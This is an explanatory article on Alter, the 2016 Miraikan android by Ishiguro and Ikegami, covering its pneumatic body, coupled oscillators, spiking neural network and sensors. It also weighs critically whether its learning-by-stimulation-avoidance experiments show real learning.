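# Alter, the android shown by Takashi Ikegami and Hiroshi Ishiguro at Miraikan in 2016

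## What was Alter, and why was it built?

Alter is a humanoid robot that two Japanese university laboratories built together and first showed in the summer of 2016 at Miraikan, the National Museum of Emerging Science and Innovation in Tokyo. It was about 155 cm tall and was fixed to a pedestal in the middle of a dark room. It had silicone skin on its face and hands and bare machinery almost everywhere else. The face had no definite age or sex. Alter swung its arms, leaned towards people and moved its mouth, but it did not hold a conversation or do any useful task. Its makers wanted to know whether such movement could make a machine seem alive.

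The press saw Alter at a preview on Friday 29 July, according to a photo caption in Aflo's *Robots that Express Humanity* (2016). Masumori's *Homeostasis by Action, Prediction, Selection in Embodied Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, says the public exhibition ran from 30 July to 6 August. A news report reposted by Worldwide Gadget (2016) mentions tranquil ambient music in the room, while Popular Science's *Do not fear this robot* describes a spotlight in pitch darkness and an electronic instrument that groaned when the robot moved its fingers.

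Miraikan's catalogue entry, *Alter*, credits six people. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, and Takashi Ikegami, a University of Tokyo professor who trained as a physicist, led the work. Kohei Ogawa was Ishiguro's colleague in Osaka. Itsuki Doi, a sound artist, was studying for a doctorate in Tokyo, and Hiroki Kojima and Atsushi Masumori also worked with Ikegami. The Osaka team handled the hardware and the Tokyo team the software, according to the Japan Media Arts Festival, which later gave the robot a prize. The division was probably not quite that strict, since the report on Worldwide Gadget credits Ogawa, from the Osaka team, with programming the control system.

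Alter's name comes from "alternative mind", as the anthropologist Lindegaard learned while spending about seven months with Ikegami's laboratory (*Parallax Machines*, 2020). The name describes an ambition and isn't evidence that Alter had a mind. Press coverage often ran together three claims: that Alter moved without a script, that it seemed alive, and that it had a mind. The first depends on the machinery and the program, and the second on the people watching. Both could be true of a robot with no mind.

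The makers built more robots in the Alter series after 2016. *From Text to Motion* (2023), a paper on connecting Alter3 to the language model GPT-4, describes that robot as the third in the series.

### Androids and artificial life

An android is a robot with a human-like form, though some people use the word more strictly. Miraikan's 2014 press release *Meet the World's Most Advanced Android Robots!* uses it for robots that closely resemble humans, and most of Ishiguro's earlier work fits that description. His best-known android, the Geminoid, is a copy of himself. His group scanned his skull with MRI to get the dimensions and took a cast of his whole body, according to *人型ロボットはどこまで進化するのか* ("How far will humanoid robots evolve?"), an article in the Japanese popular-science magazine Otona no Kagaku. They also reproduced the texture of his skin, his scattered white hairs and the down on his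 fingers.

Lana Sinapayen, a member of Ikegami's laboratory, told Lindegaard that a person might mistake one of the Osaka androids for a human, but "as soon as they start moving, you see that they are robots". By her account, Alter began as an attempt to fix this problem. The team wanted a robot whose movement looked natural to people, though she added that it did not have to move like a human.

Ikegami approached the problem as a researcher in artificial life (ALife), a field that tries to understand life by building systems in software, machines or chemistry that behave like living things. ALIFE Lab., a group whose core members include Ikegami, describes the field as an attempt to learn what life is by making it "virtually", with algorithms and robots as well as the methods of biology. ALife researchers are interested in processes. They build something that was never alive and watch for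 behaviour that resembles that of a living cell, which a biologist could study by taking the cell apart.

Much of Ikegami's work involves nothing humanlike. His slides for *ALTER3*, a talk about the later robot, include simulated chemical reactions and oil droplets that move by themselves. An oil droplet has no face or skin and cannot talk, so if it seems alive to anyone, that must be because of how it behaves. Alter applies the same idea to a machine with arms and a head.

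### What the bare machinery was for

If a robot's body plainly looks like a machine, any impression of life must come mainly from the way it moves. Kyodo News' *New humanoid robot "Alter" exhibited at Tokyo museum* (2016) gave this as the reason the developers left Alter's mechanical parts in view. They wanted people to see its complex finger and hand movements and find it lifelike because of them, not because of its looks. This impression is usually called life-likeness, meaning an observer's sense that something is alive, whether or not it is.

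Alter's face follows from the same reasoning. Lindegaard's informants at the laboratory called the design "neutral" and wanted a robot that seemed ageless, genderless and without a culture. A face with a definite age and sex would have given visitors a character to respond to before the robot moved.

The test was decent but imperfect, because it didn't rule out the effect of Alter's appearance. Alter still had a human face, human-looking hands and a torso of roughly human build, and people are quick to read intention into faces. Lab members told Lindegaard that the robot had a human form because it should be able to take part in the same bodily space as people. The darkness, the spotlight and the music could also make a moving object eerie or appealing, regardless of how a computer chose its movements.

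Ishiguro and Ikegami also expected to learn different things from Alter. According to the team's project statement, STARTS Prize's *Alter*, both were asking "What is life?" but had different hypotheses about the answer. Their remarks at the press preview, reported by Worldwide Gadget, show the difference fairly well.

Ishiguro wanted to show that an android can look human without having a human shape. He thought people might perceive an object as a human being even though it contains none of the proteins of a human body. For him, the philosophical question was how people tell the inanimate from the living. Visitors' reactions to the bare machine can support or weaken his hypothesis, depending on whether they feel they have met somebody or see only a machine.

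Ikegami believed that "life resides within the movement of an object" and not in the substances that make it up. Visitors' reactions to Alter could do little to support this claim. Even if every visitor had said that Alter seemed alive, that would show only that movement can produce the impression of life. Someone who holds that life requires metabolism or reproduction could accept that result and still deny that Alter was any closer to being alive. Ikegami's conclusion needs a further premise, roughly that life is nothing more than the kind of movement that gives this impression, and an exhibition cannot establish that premise.

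Ishiguro also sometimes drew conclusions about the robot's interior from what people felt when they saw it. In Reuters' *New Japanese Humanoid Robot Controls Its Own Movements* (2016), he said that if people could feel something true to life in Alter, it would be the first robot to be "humanlike from inside".

The two groups had a smaller disagreement about the goal. Ishiguro spoke of looking human, while Ikegami's laboratory was content with movement that looked natural but not particularly human. A cat or a crab seems alive without seeming human, so a robot could meet Ikegami's standard without meeting Ishiguro's.

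### Otonaroid, and what a remotely operated android does

Miraikan already had another android, Otonaroid, which looks like an adult woman. Ishiguro's group made it with the advertising company Dentsu. The museum put it on display on 25 June 2014 and gave it the job of science communicator. The exhibition ran until November 2023, according to Tokyo Art Beat's *Android*. The catalogue entry for Alter suggests viewing the two robots side by side, with Otonaroid representing appearance and Alter representing movement.

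Miraikan's *Otonaroid* describes the older robot as a "remote control type". Remote control is one of two common ways to make an android move, and the other is a script. With a script, an engineer decides in advance where each joint should be at each moment, and the robot moves the same way every time. With remote control, a person supplies the movement as it happens. When Ishiguro spoke into a microphone in another place, the Geminoid's mouth moved in time with his words and a loudspeaker played his voice. He could also move its face and limbs to some extent. The Japan Times (2014) reported that visitors to Miraikan would be able to control Otonaroid, prompting it to speak and watching its expression change.

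In both arrangements, the behaviour comes from a person, who either planned it earlier or is controlling the robot live. A visitor charmed by Otonaroid's conversation may well be responding to the operator. The team wanted to remove this dependence on a person. Lab members told Lindegaard that they hoped Alter could operate without a human at the controls. According to the STARTS Prize statement, the movements of Alter's whole body arise in real time, and sensors pick up how visitors respond.

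The Geminoid, an earlier android modelled on Ishiguro, already made some movements without a script. It moved its head and rocked its body at random when idle, and its makers added some of Ishiguro's own habits, such as jiggling a leg. These small touches were meant to keep it from looking like a corpse, whereas Alter's whole performance was unscripted movement.

Dropping speech also had a practical advantage. Ogawa remarked at the preview that it is extremely difficult to keep up a conversation with an android for ten minutes, whereas people could easily watch Alter move for that long. People compare a robot's speech with human speech, and a robot in 2016 would have compared badly, but they have no settled idea of how a half-bare machine on a pedestal should move its arms.

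As an experiment, though, the pairing with Otonaroid changes too much at once. Otonaroid has the finished look of a woman, sits on a couch and talks, with a person controlling what it says, while Alter has exposed joints, is silent and runs on a program. If visitors find Alter more alive, the reason could be its movement, its silence, or Otonaroid's failure to meet the higher standard it was meant to meet. A stricter test would keep one body and change only what drives it, for instance by showing some visitors a recorded loop and others the live program.

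### A body that runs on compressed air

Alter's body had 42 axes, or independently driven directions of movement. A joint that can both bend and twist needs two axes. Each arm had six axes in the experiments Masumori describes. A pneumatic actuator, which uses compressed air to move a joint, drove each axis.

Lindegaard writes that Alter's body was originally an android copy of a famous performer of traditional Japanese storytelling, which the team later reworked. He is the only source for this. If he is right, the makers removed the likeness the android had been built to have.

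An outside computer controlled Alter by sending commands, each of which named one axis and gave it a target position, a whole number from 1 to 255. The commands went over a network connection to a program called the Geminoid server, which passed them on to the robot. Each axis also had a potentiometer, a sensor whose electrical resistance changes as the joint turns, which let the computer track the joint's actual position. The refresh interval was 50 milliseconds, so the 42 axes together produced 840 position readings a second.

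The potentiometers were necessary because the joints often failed to reach the positions set by the computer. Air takes time to flow into an actuator and build up pressure, so a new command may arrive before the arm has finished responding to the last one. Air is also springy, and a joint comes to rest where the push of the air balances the weight of the arm and the friction in the mechanism. An elbow sent to position 200 might therefore stop at 185. *Personogenesis Through Imitating Human Behavior in a Humanoid Robot "Alter3"* (2021) attributes the same problem in Alter3, a later air-driven robot, to physical constraints, latency, and actuators with too little torque, or turning force, to position the axes precisely. Masumori used the gap between the commanded and actual positions as the signal for one of his learning experiments on Alter.

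Engineers put up with this because air can make a robot's movement smoother and more flexible. Osaka University's *Basic skeleton of Affetto, a child-like android capable of smooth, realistic movement* (2015) reports that another Osaka team chose a pneumatic drive for this reason. Lindegaard likewise counts air among the keys to Alter's fluid motion. Because an air-driven joint gives a little and arrives a little late, it does not jerk to a halt as people expect a robot to.

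The pneumatic actuators further complicate the test, since some of what seemed alive in Alter may have come from them and not from the program. Even a plain recorded script would presumably have looked softer on this body than on one with stiff electric motors. But the actuators only smoothed the movement, and the control system still had to set 42 target positions over and over for as long as the museum was open. A set of oscillators and a simulated network of 1,000 nerve cells generated those positions instead of a human operator, with sensors around the robot feeding in what was happening in the room.

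## How did Alter produce its movements?

Alter's oscillators supplied a rhythm, and its simulated nerve cells supplied a less regular signal. These cells formed a spiking neural network, in which each cell builds up charge and sends brief pulses called spikes. The sensors belonged to what Masumori calls an "autonomous sensor network", which had some activity of its own.

When a visitor walks up to the pedestal, a distance sensor at Alter's feet detects them, and its reading becomes an input current to a small group of simulated nerve cells. These cells spike and set off others. The computer counts how many of ten specific cells are firing and turns the count into a target position for one axis of, say, the left arm. Compressed air moves the arm, the visitor leans in or steps back, and the distance reading changes again. The oscillators run continuously, even when nobody is in the room.

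The team's paper on the robot is *A New Design Principle for an Autonomous Robot* (2017), by Doi, Ikegami, Masumori, Kojima, Ogawa and Ishiguro. Ikegami cites it in his slides as the reference for the 2016 Alter. In his thesis, Masumori describes the neural network in enough detail for a programmer to rebuild most of it, but he only names the oscillators and gives no equations for them.

### A rhythm that drifts

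The oscillators served as Alter's central pattern generator (CPG), a circuit that produces rhythmic signals without rhythmic input. In animals, CPGs are groups of neurons that drive walking, breathing and digestion. Part of the evidence is that a cat can still make walking movements after a surgeon has disconnected its cerebrum, so the rhythm must come from lower in the nervous system, much of it from the spinal cord.

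A biological CPG sets the rhythm of a movement and also changes the effect of a stimulus according to the point the rhythm has reached. If something touches the top of a cat's paw while the paw is in the air, the leg lifts higher, but the same touch while the paw is on the ground makes the leg push down harder.

Alter could not walk, but its makers borrowed the principle of the spinal circuits that produce the rhythm of walking. The Japan Media Arts Festival describes a generator of periodic signals modelled on these circuits. Masumori describes it more specifically as a set of coupled phase oscillators.

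A phase oscillator is about the simplest possible model of a rhythm. It leaves out everything about a repeating movement except how far through the cycle it has got, which it represents as an angle, θ, like the hand of a clock. On its own, the hand turns at a constant natural frequency, ω. Coupling makes the speed of each hand depend on the position of the other. For two oscillators, the standard form (not necessarily the one in Alter's program) is:

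dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + K sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

K is the strength of the coupling. When the second hand is ahead by less than half a turn, the sine term is positive in the first equation and negative in the second, so the first hand speeds up and the second slows down. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate at which the gap between them, φ = θ₂ − θ₁, changes:

dφ/dt = (ω₂ − ω₁) − 2K sin φ

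A sine never exceeds 1, so the coupling can cancel a difference in natural frequency of at most 2K. If the difference is smaller than that, the phase gap settles at a constant value and the two rhythms lock together. Otherwise, the gap keeps changing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one oscillator has a natural frequency of 1.0 Hz and the other 1.2 Hz, a difference of about 1.26 radians per second. They lock when the coupling strength K is at least about 0.63 per second, and both then run at 1.1 Hz. Two arms driven by them would keep repeating the same joint pattern. At K = 0.5 the coupling is too weak to lock them, and the phase gap between them runs through a full cycle about every 8.3 seconds (2π divided by the square root of 1.26² − 1²).

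The drift is uneven. For 4.7 of those 8.3 seconds, the faster oscillator is between an eighth and three-eighths of a cycle ahead, and the gap changes slowly. The gap then moves through the other three-quarters of a cycle in the remaining 3.6 seconds. Someone watching the arms would see them keep a fairly steady relation, lose it, and regain it, without an engineer having to script the lapse.

This is at least one way to produce the behaviour described in the team's STARTS Prize statement, a basic rhythm that is cyclical yet gradually deviates from its original pattern. Two drifting oscillators would become dull within a minute or so because the same slip repeats, but larger sets can behave much less regularly. Outside influence also has a large effect near the boundary between drifting and locking. With the same two frequencies, K = 0.6 lengthens the slip to about 17 seconds, and K = 0.65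 eliminates it. A sensor that slightly altered the coupling could therefore change the whole character of the movement.

Engineers who put CPGs in robots usually want the oscillators to lock, because a walking machine falls over if its legs lose step. Alter stayed in place, so its rhythm could drift without making it fall. CPGs combined with spiking networks are still used for practical jobs, such as steering a swimming robot around obstacles in *Obstacle Avoidance Using Population Vector Code-Based SNN-CPG Controller for Robotic Fish* (Asada, Furuhashi and colleagues, 2026).

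### One simulated neuron

For the neural network, Masumori used a model that Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003. It needs little computing power and can reproduce the firing patterns of many kinds of neuron in the cerebral cortex. Each neuron has two equations and a reset rule:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 mV, v becomes c and u becomes u + d.

Here v is the neuron's membrane potential, the voltage across its outer surface, in millivolts. I is the input current, and time is in milliseconds. The variable u stands for the processes that bring a real neuron back to rest after it fires. It is subtracted in the first equation, so a high u holds the voltage down.

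With Masumori's settings and no input, the neuron rests at −70 mV. After a small rise, the voltage falls back to that level. If input suddenly raises it past about −55 mV, the v² term makes it climb faster and faster until it reaches 30 mV, which counts as a spike. The voltage then resets to −65 mV and u increases, making the neuron harder to fire for a while. If the input current stays above about 4, the neuron has no resting point and fires repeatedly.

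The constants a, b, c and d determine a neuron's type. In Masumori's excitatory neurons, whose spikes make other neurons more likely to fire, each spike raises u by 8, and the effect fades over roughly 50 milliseconds (a = 0.02). In the inhibitory neurons, whose spikes make others less likely to fire, each spike raises u by 2, and the effect fades over roughly 10 milliseconds (a = 0.1), so they can fire in quicker succession. The constant b, which sets how strongly u follows the voltage, is 0.2 for both types.

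Masumori, who worked on Alter's software, treats the Izhikevich neuron model and the CPG's oscillators as separate components, as does the Japan Media Arts Festival. Their account is better than that of some press reports, which confused the two. Newsweek's *New Robot Doesn't Need Humans to Control it*, for example, said that the CPG itself was based on the Izhikevich neuron. The mistake is easy to make, since an animal's CPG consists of neurons and an engineer could build an artificial one from Izhikevich neurons.

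### From a thousand neurons to two arms

The network had 1,000 neurons, 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory, a ratio that Masumori calls standard in simulations and close to the biological one. Every neuron was connected to every other, making about a million connections. Each connection had a weight, which set the size of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron. The program chose the starting weights at random, between 0 and 5 for excitatory neurons and between −5 and 0 for inhibitory ones. Nobody designed the wiring so that a particular group of neurons would raise an arm. A learning rule adjusted the weights between excitatory neurons as the network ran.

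In each simulated millisecond, a neuron's input current was the sum of the weighted spikes arriving from other neurons, any stimulation from a sensor, and random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 mV. The noise made neurons fire spontaneously. Without it, a network at rest would have stayed inactive if it received no sensor input.

The opposite danger was that all the neurons would fire together. The excitatory neurons outnumbered the inhibitory ones by four to one and their starting weights were just as large, so activity could easily spread through the whole network in a burst. Masumori dealt with this by giving each neuron a limited stock of resources for sending signals. Each spike uses up part of the stock, which takes about 200 milliseconds to recover, so a neuron that has been firing rapidly soon has little left. In his preliminary tests, this kept both the bursting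 and the firing rate fairly stable as the network grew. On a robot, a network-wide burst would presumably have thrown every joint of both arms to one side at once.

The program fed each sensor signal into 25 excitatory neurons that it picked at random. In one of Masumori's experiments, a distance sensor reading of 60 or more produced a current equal to half the reading, and a lower reading produced none. A reading of 80 gave each input neuron a current of 40, about ten times what it needed to fire continuously.

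The program randomly picked ten excitatory neurons as output neurons for each axis. Each arm had six axes, so the two arms used 120 output neurons. The number of output neurons firing for an axis determined its position. Masumori gives no formula for the conversion, but if it was proportional, four firing neurons would move the axis to about 102 on Alter's scale of 1 to 255.

He writes that spikes were counted "at each time step", which probably means the 50 milliseconds between updates of the joints rather than each simulated millisecond. A neuron that fires ten times a second is silent in 99 milliseconds out of 100, so a count over one millisecond would nearly always be zero, and the arm would hardly leave its end position. Over 50 milliseconds, ten such neurons would produce about five spikes, which is enough to use.

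Nothing in this scheme explicitly coordinates the elbow with the shoulder. Any coordination between them had to come from the connections between neurons, from the body, or from the oscillators.

It is hard to judge how much of the movement came from the oscillators. Masumori's description of the arms comes from experiments in which the neural network ran without the other two parts. It covers 12 of the robot's 42 axes, and he does not explain how the network and the oscillators divided or shared the joints during the rest of the exhibition. Gizmodo's headline, *This Robot That Runs Entirely off a Neural Network is Creepy*, could be true of the arms during those experiments, but it is wrong about the normal exhibition set-up.

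### What the sensors did

Masumori cites a sensor network built by Maruyama, Oka and Ikegami (2013) as the basis for Alter's "sensory organs". *Creating space-time affordances via an autonomous sensor network* describes a system of many sensor units that respond to one another as well as to their surroundings. An artificial chemistry, a simulation of substances that react according to rules the programmer invents, sets how sensitive each unit is at any moment.

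Their network had a resting state under normal conditions and a resonating state when something, such as the light, changed. They studied the switch between the two with an emulator, a software stand-in for the network. They also built an installation that turned the sensor states into sound, so people could hear the network change state.

If Alter's version worked the same way, a visitor could stand in the same place twice and affect the robot differently each time, because the sensors' sensitivity would have changed in between. That would make the robot harder to predict even before a signal reached a neuron.

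Sources disagree about what Alter's sensors measured. The Japan Media Arts Festival and the report reposted by Worldwide Gadget list brightness and distance. Newsweek and Popular Science list sound, temperature, humidity and proximity, and The Guardian Nigeria's *New humanoid robot controls its own movements* lists movement, temperature and humidity. Distance has the strongest support, since Masumori used distance sensors in his experiments, and brightness is also well supported.

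The longer lists of sensors could still be right, because a short catalogue text may leave some out and humidity is among the index terms of the 2013 paper. But the several press reports with similar lists are weaker evidence than they seem, because reporters were copying from one another. Popular Science and Gizmodo both credit Engadget for their account of the control system. In any case, temperature and humidity change slowly in a museum room, so they might have changed how Alter generally moved over an afternoon, but they would not explain why it lifted a hand when somebody came near.

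Popular Science also describes a neural network that switches between a set movement mode and a "chaos" mode. Neither Masumori nor the STARTS Prize statement mentions such a switch. The description may be a garbled account of how the oscillators lock and drift, or of the sensor network's two states. The switch may also have been a real setting that the team didn't describe.

Alter would have kept moving in an empty room, because a central pattern generator (CPG) runs without rhythmic input and the noise kept the neurons firing. Its sensors modified movement already under way. The magazine's verdict that the movements were "merely reactionary" is therefore easier to reject.

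### What "not scripted" means

The team claims that nothing determined Alter's movements beforehand, and Ars Electronica's *Interactive Art+* makes the same claim in nearly the same words. This is fair as long as one is clear about the many things people did determine beforehand.

Alter's builders chose the equations, the number of neurons, what the sensors would measure, which signals would reach the network, and how a count of firing neurons would become the position of a joint. They did not choose the order of the movements, so nobody could have looked up in advance whether the left arm would rise at ten past two while the head turned to the right.

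People controlled the procedure that generated Alter's movements, so Gizmodo's statement that the movements were "100 percent free of any human control" is wrong. A programmer could have changed the performance immediately by strengthening the coupling between the oscillators or reducing the noise, without specifying any gestures.

Alter also groaned as it moved its fingers. Gizmodo identifies the groans as sine waves, or pure tones, and The Guardian Nigeria calls them singing. Someone wrote the rule that turned finger movements into tones, but the resulting tune was not composed.

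Alter's movements were only partly random, though The Guardian Nigeria calls them "random". Chance affected them through the noise and the random starting weights, but what Alter did at one moment also shaped what it did next. An oscillator's next position depends on its last one, and a neuron that has just fired is less likely to fire again immediately. A robot that received a new random target for each joint 20 times a second would only twitch. Nakazawa Hideki's jury statement for the Japan Media Arts Festival is roughly right to place the robot in the gap between "complete control and complete irregularity".

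An unpredictable movement isn't necessarily a choice. Given the same starting weights, noise and sensor readings, Alter's program would presumably have sent the same commands to the joints. Those conditions never recurred in the museum because visitors don't repeat themselves exactly and the computer kept generating new noise. Futurism's *Eerie New Robot Mimics Human Expressions and Responds to Stimuli* nevertheless describes an attempt to create a robot that can "will" itself to move, and gives the shuddering of Alter's torso as an example of the system's own volition.

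Newsweek explains the same shudder differently, reporting that the researchers assigned particular movements to particular situations and that the torso shuddered when a crowd was near. If that is correct, this movement was scripted in the narrow sense that a person chose both the action and its trigger, and only the timing depended on the visitors. It would also be an exception to the team's claim that nothing was determined beforehand, unless a crowd merely strengthened an input that then produced shaking. The shudder would not require volition in either case.

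## Did Alter learn anything during the exhibition?

A learning rule kept adjusting the connections between excitatory neurons in Alter's neural network. Masumori tested whether Alter could learn in two experiments during the week at Miraikan. In the first, Alter could stop a stimulus by raising a hand when people were near, and its success rate rose to about 70%. In the second, it could reduce a stimulus by bringing its arms closer to their commanded positions, and its success rate rose to about 75%. Alter's behaviour therefore changed, but Masumori did not report the comparison that would show whether the learning rule was responsible.

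### A rule about which neuron fires first

The rule is called spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). The connection from one neuron to another gets stronger if the first neuron fires shortly before the second, and weaker if it fires shortly after. Biologists have found STDP in living brains and in neurons grown in a dish.

Masumori's version gives the change in a connection's weight, Δw, as:

Δw = A(1 − 1/τ)^Δt, if the sending neuron fires first

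Δw = −A(1 − 1/τ)^|Δt|, if the receiving neuron fires first

Δt is the time between the two spikes in milliseconds, A sets the size of the largest change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart. He doesn't give the values he used on Alter, but one of his illustrations uses A = 0.1 and τ = 20. With those values, a gap of 5 milliseconds changes the weight by about 0.077, and a gap of 40 milliseconds changes it by about 0.013.

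### Learning without a reward signal

STDP acts on one pair of neurons at a time, but it can lead a whole network to repeat any action that stops a stimulus. Ikegami's laboratory calls this learning by stimulation avoidance (LSA) and proposed it to explain a 2001 experiment by Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom. They grew rat brain cells in a dish, stimulated some of them electrically, and switched the current off whenever another group of cells fired in the desired way. After enough repetitions, the cells fired that way quickly and reliably.

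In a two-neuron example of these steps, a sensor makes the input neuron fire every 10 milliseconds, while the output neuron fires only occasionally, because of noise. The output neuron happens to fire 4 milliseconds after an input spike, causing an action that immediately stops the stimulus. With the values above, STDP strengthens the connection from input to output by 0.081.

If the stimulus had continued, the input neuron would have fired again 6 milliseconds later, and STDP would have weakened the connection by 0.074, cancelling most of the gain. Because the stimulus has stopped, the input neuron does not fire then, and the connection keeps the full 0.081. The next time the sensor is active, the output neuron is slightly more likely to fire, which makes the action slightly more likely.

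If an output neuron's firing doesn't affect the stimulus, the input neuron keeps firing regardless, so the strengthening and weakening of the connection between them roughly balance over many spikes. If the output neuron's firing starts a stimulus, input spikes tend to follow output spikes and the connection weakens.

In LSA, each connection changes only according to the timing of the two neurons it joins. The program doesn't calculate how well the network is doing and send the result to all the neurons. Other researchers have trained spiking networks with a reward signal of that kind, often modelled on the brain's dopamine system.

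Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, tested the idea on 20 simulated networks of 100 neurons each. They stimulated ten neurons and stopped when at least four neurons fired in one output group while fewer than four fired in another. Eighteen networks learned the task, eventually producing the pattern after about 0.4 seconds of stimulation. None succeeded without stimulation.

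However, the firing rates of the two output groups had risen equally. The aim had been to make one group more active than the other, but the networks met the condition because the groups fired at different moments. To get a difference in firing rates, the researchers had to suppress network-wide bursts and add a second stimulus that began whenever the unwanted group fired. A network can evidently score well on a task like this while becoming more active overall.

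An earlier version of the paper, Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami's *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* (2016), gives another example, a simulated robot in a walled arena. When the robot was stimulated near walls and could stop the stimulation by turning away, it ended up spending 43% of its time near them. A robot under constant stimulation spent 64% of its time there. It could not learn avoidance, but high activity in its network made it steer at random, which sometimes took it away from a wall. Robots that received the same amount of stimulation as the learning robots, but at times unrelated to the walls, spent more than 80% of their time near them. Without these comparisons, it would be easy to overestimate or underestimate how much learning affected the first robot's behavior.

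### Raising hands

In Masumori's first museum experiment, a distance sensor at Alter's feet supplied the stimulus. Each input neuron received a current equal to half the sensor's reading if the reading was at least 60, and no current otherwise. The reading presumably rose as people came closer, since he says the stimulus came when people surrounded Alter. When Alter raised a hand, the program removed the stimulus for 1.65 seconds, even if the visitors stayed where they were.

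The success rate rose quickly in the first 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) and settled near 70%. Masumori concludes that Alter had learned to raise its hands to the audience.

He calculated the rate by dividing the number of times per minute the hand rose above a threshold by the number of stimuli per minute. As he describes it, a raise didn't have to follow a stimulus to count. If visitors set off 20 stimuli in a minute and the hand rose 14 times, the score would be 70% regardless of when it rose. An arm that waved constantly could therefore score well without responding to anyone. The program may have counted only raises made during a stimulus, but he doesn't say so, and even then a frequently waving arm would often succeed by chance.

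The hands might have gone up more often over time simply because firing increased overall. The number of output neurons firing determined the position of each joint, so an overall increase would have pushed the joints towards one end of their range. This would have raised the hands more often if that end was up for the joints that lift them.

STDP can produce such an increase without any successful avoidance. In their 2017 simulations, Sinapayen and colleagues found that strongly stimulated neurons strengthen their outgoing connections by default. In *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020), Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues compared stimuli that a simulated network could stop with stimuli that ended at random. The connections from the input neurons grew in both cases when strengthening and weakening were equally powerful, but only in the first case when weakening was stronger. In his account of the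 Alter experiments, Masumori does not say which version of STDP he used.

Alter's slow body is also a problem for LSA. In *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents*, Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2020) say that an action must affect the stimulus within about 20 milliseconds in a network of two neurons, and within 40 in their networks of 100. They acknowledge that their earlier work ignored the time an action takes. Alter's joints refreshed every 50 milliseconds, and compressed air then had to lift the arm. What happened in Alter therefore can't quite match the two-neuron case, in which a single output spike promptly ends the stimulus.

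LSA might still have worked if the neurons kept firing while the arm went up. Some output neurons would then have been active just as the stimulus stopped, and their connections could have strengthened. Sinapayen and colleagues mention a sustained response as one way to deal with bodies being slower than synapses. Masumori doesn't show that Alter's network sustained its firing in this way.

### Matching the command

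The second experiment, which Masumori calls "smooth movement", did not depend on visitors. The stimulus came from the difference between C, the position the computer had commanded for a joint, and P, the position the joint's sensor reported:

e = 30|C − P|/255

If the command was 200 and the joint had reached 149, the difference was 51, a fifth of 255, so e was 6. A difference of 34 gave a current of about 4, which is enough to make one of these neurons fire continuously. Smaller differences would only have made neurons that were already firing from noise fire somewhat more often.

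In the second experiment, the current fell because the error itself had fallen, and in that respect it is a better test of LSA than hand-raising. Raising a hand doesn't make a visitor disappear, so the program had to cut off the current artificially.

The success rate rose gradually to near 75%. Masumori takes this to mean that Alter learned to move much more smoothly, but the rate measures how closely the arm followed its commands, which isn't quite the same as smoothness. The network could change only the commands, for example by making the commanded movements smaller, and not the weight of the arm or the speed of the air.

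In the extreme case, it could have sent almost the same command repeatedly until the arm caught up and the stimulus disappeared. In the 2016 version of their paper, Sinapayen and colleagues point out that LSA can work this way, leading a network to shut out all stimulation. Masumori doesn't report how far or how abruptly Alter's arms moved, so the success rate alone can't show whether they moved gracefully or hardly moved at all.

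It is also unclear what counted as success. Masumori says he counted the times that e fell below 0.1. But an error of one unit gives 30/255, or about 0.12, so taken literally, only an exact match would pass. Three exact matches for every four stimuli would be very surprising from an arm driven by compressed air. He may have applied the threshold before multiplying by 30, in which case an error of up to 25 units would pass and the result would be much less impressive.

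### Changes in the joints and neurons

Masumori also analysed recordings of the joints and neurons from the second experiment. He used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most. It can reduce the activity of 1,000 neurons to a single point on a graph, which moves as the pattern of activity changes. Each of his points was an average over 100 time steps.

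The points for both the joints and the neurons shifted gradually during the experiment, and the neural activity was more diverse in the second half than in the first. For comparison, he gave the network random input with the same range as e. The resulting points were widely scattered, with no clear change over time.

This is decent evidence that the gradual shift was more than the network's usual response to any input of that strength. The greater diversity is also slight evidence against the arms having nearly stopped, since a network that kept sending the same commands would probably have had less varied activity.

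It is much weaker evidence of learning, because a network can change without getting better at anything. The joints don't provide independent confirmation, because the neurons set their target positions. Unlike the real stimulus, random input is outside the network's control and lacks the patterns that a slowly moving arm produces. Those patterns could have made the activity shift over time even if no connection had changed.

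### The missing comparison

Masumori reports no run on Alter with learning switched off, in which the connection weights would have stayed fixed while the robot faced the same task. If the hand-raising score had still climbed in the first 17 minutes of such a run, the cause would have to be the crowd, the scoring or the machinery.

A second useful comparison would have left STDP on but stopped the stimulus at random times. The network would still have received plenty of stimulation, but its actions would not have affected when the stimulus stopped. A rise in the score under those conditions would suggest a general increase in activity.

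He made this second comparison elsewhere in his thesis, using cultures of about 100 rat neurons that controlled a virtual robot. Reaction times fell by at least 30% in all six experiments when the right firing pattern stopped the stimulus, but in only one of six when the stimulus stopped at random. He also checked whether the cells had simply become more active, and found that firing had increased mainly in the short period after each stimulus when it could stop the stimulus. The cultures succeeded in two of five experiments with a real wheeled robot, which was a harder task.

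Masumori also simulated networks of 1,000 neurons, the size used on Alter, and found that they could learn to avoid a stimulus, though more slowly than networks of 100. Each neuron in the larger networks had 50 connections, whereas every neuron in Alter's network was connected to every other. These results make it plausible that LSA contributed to the higher scores at Miraikan, but they can't show how much, because Alter had a different body, different tasks and a changing crowd around it.

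Masumori calls the Alter results "preliminary" and doesn't say how many runs each success curve represents. He ran both experiments without the oscillators and the autonomous sensor network, so even a convincing result would apply only to the spiking network and the arms. It would not show whether the learned behaviour survived when the oscillators were running too.

### "Desire" and "intention"

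Masumori writes that in the hand-raising task, Alter could be said to have "a desire for greeting" the people around it. In the second task, the desire is to control its body as expected, and the difference between C and P is a gap between Alter's "intention" and its movement.

"Desire" here refers to the tendency of a network with STDP to repeat whatever stops a stimulus. Nothing in the network represented a person or a greeting. The input neurons received a current that could also have come from a thermometer. The experimenters chose to have nearby people start the current and a raised hand stop it. If they had chosen a lowered hand instead, successful learning would have produced a robot that kept its hands down around visitors, and few people would have called that behavior a desire to greet them.

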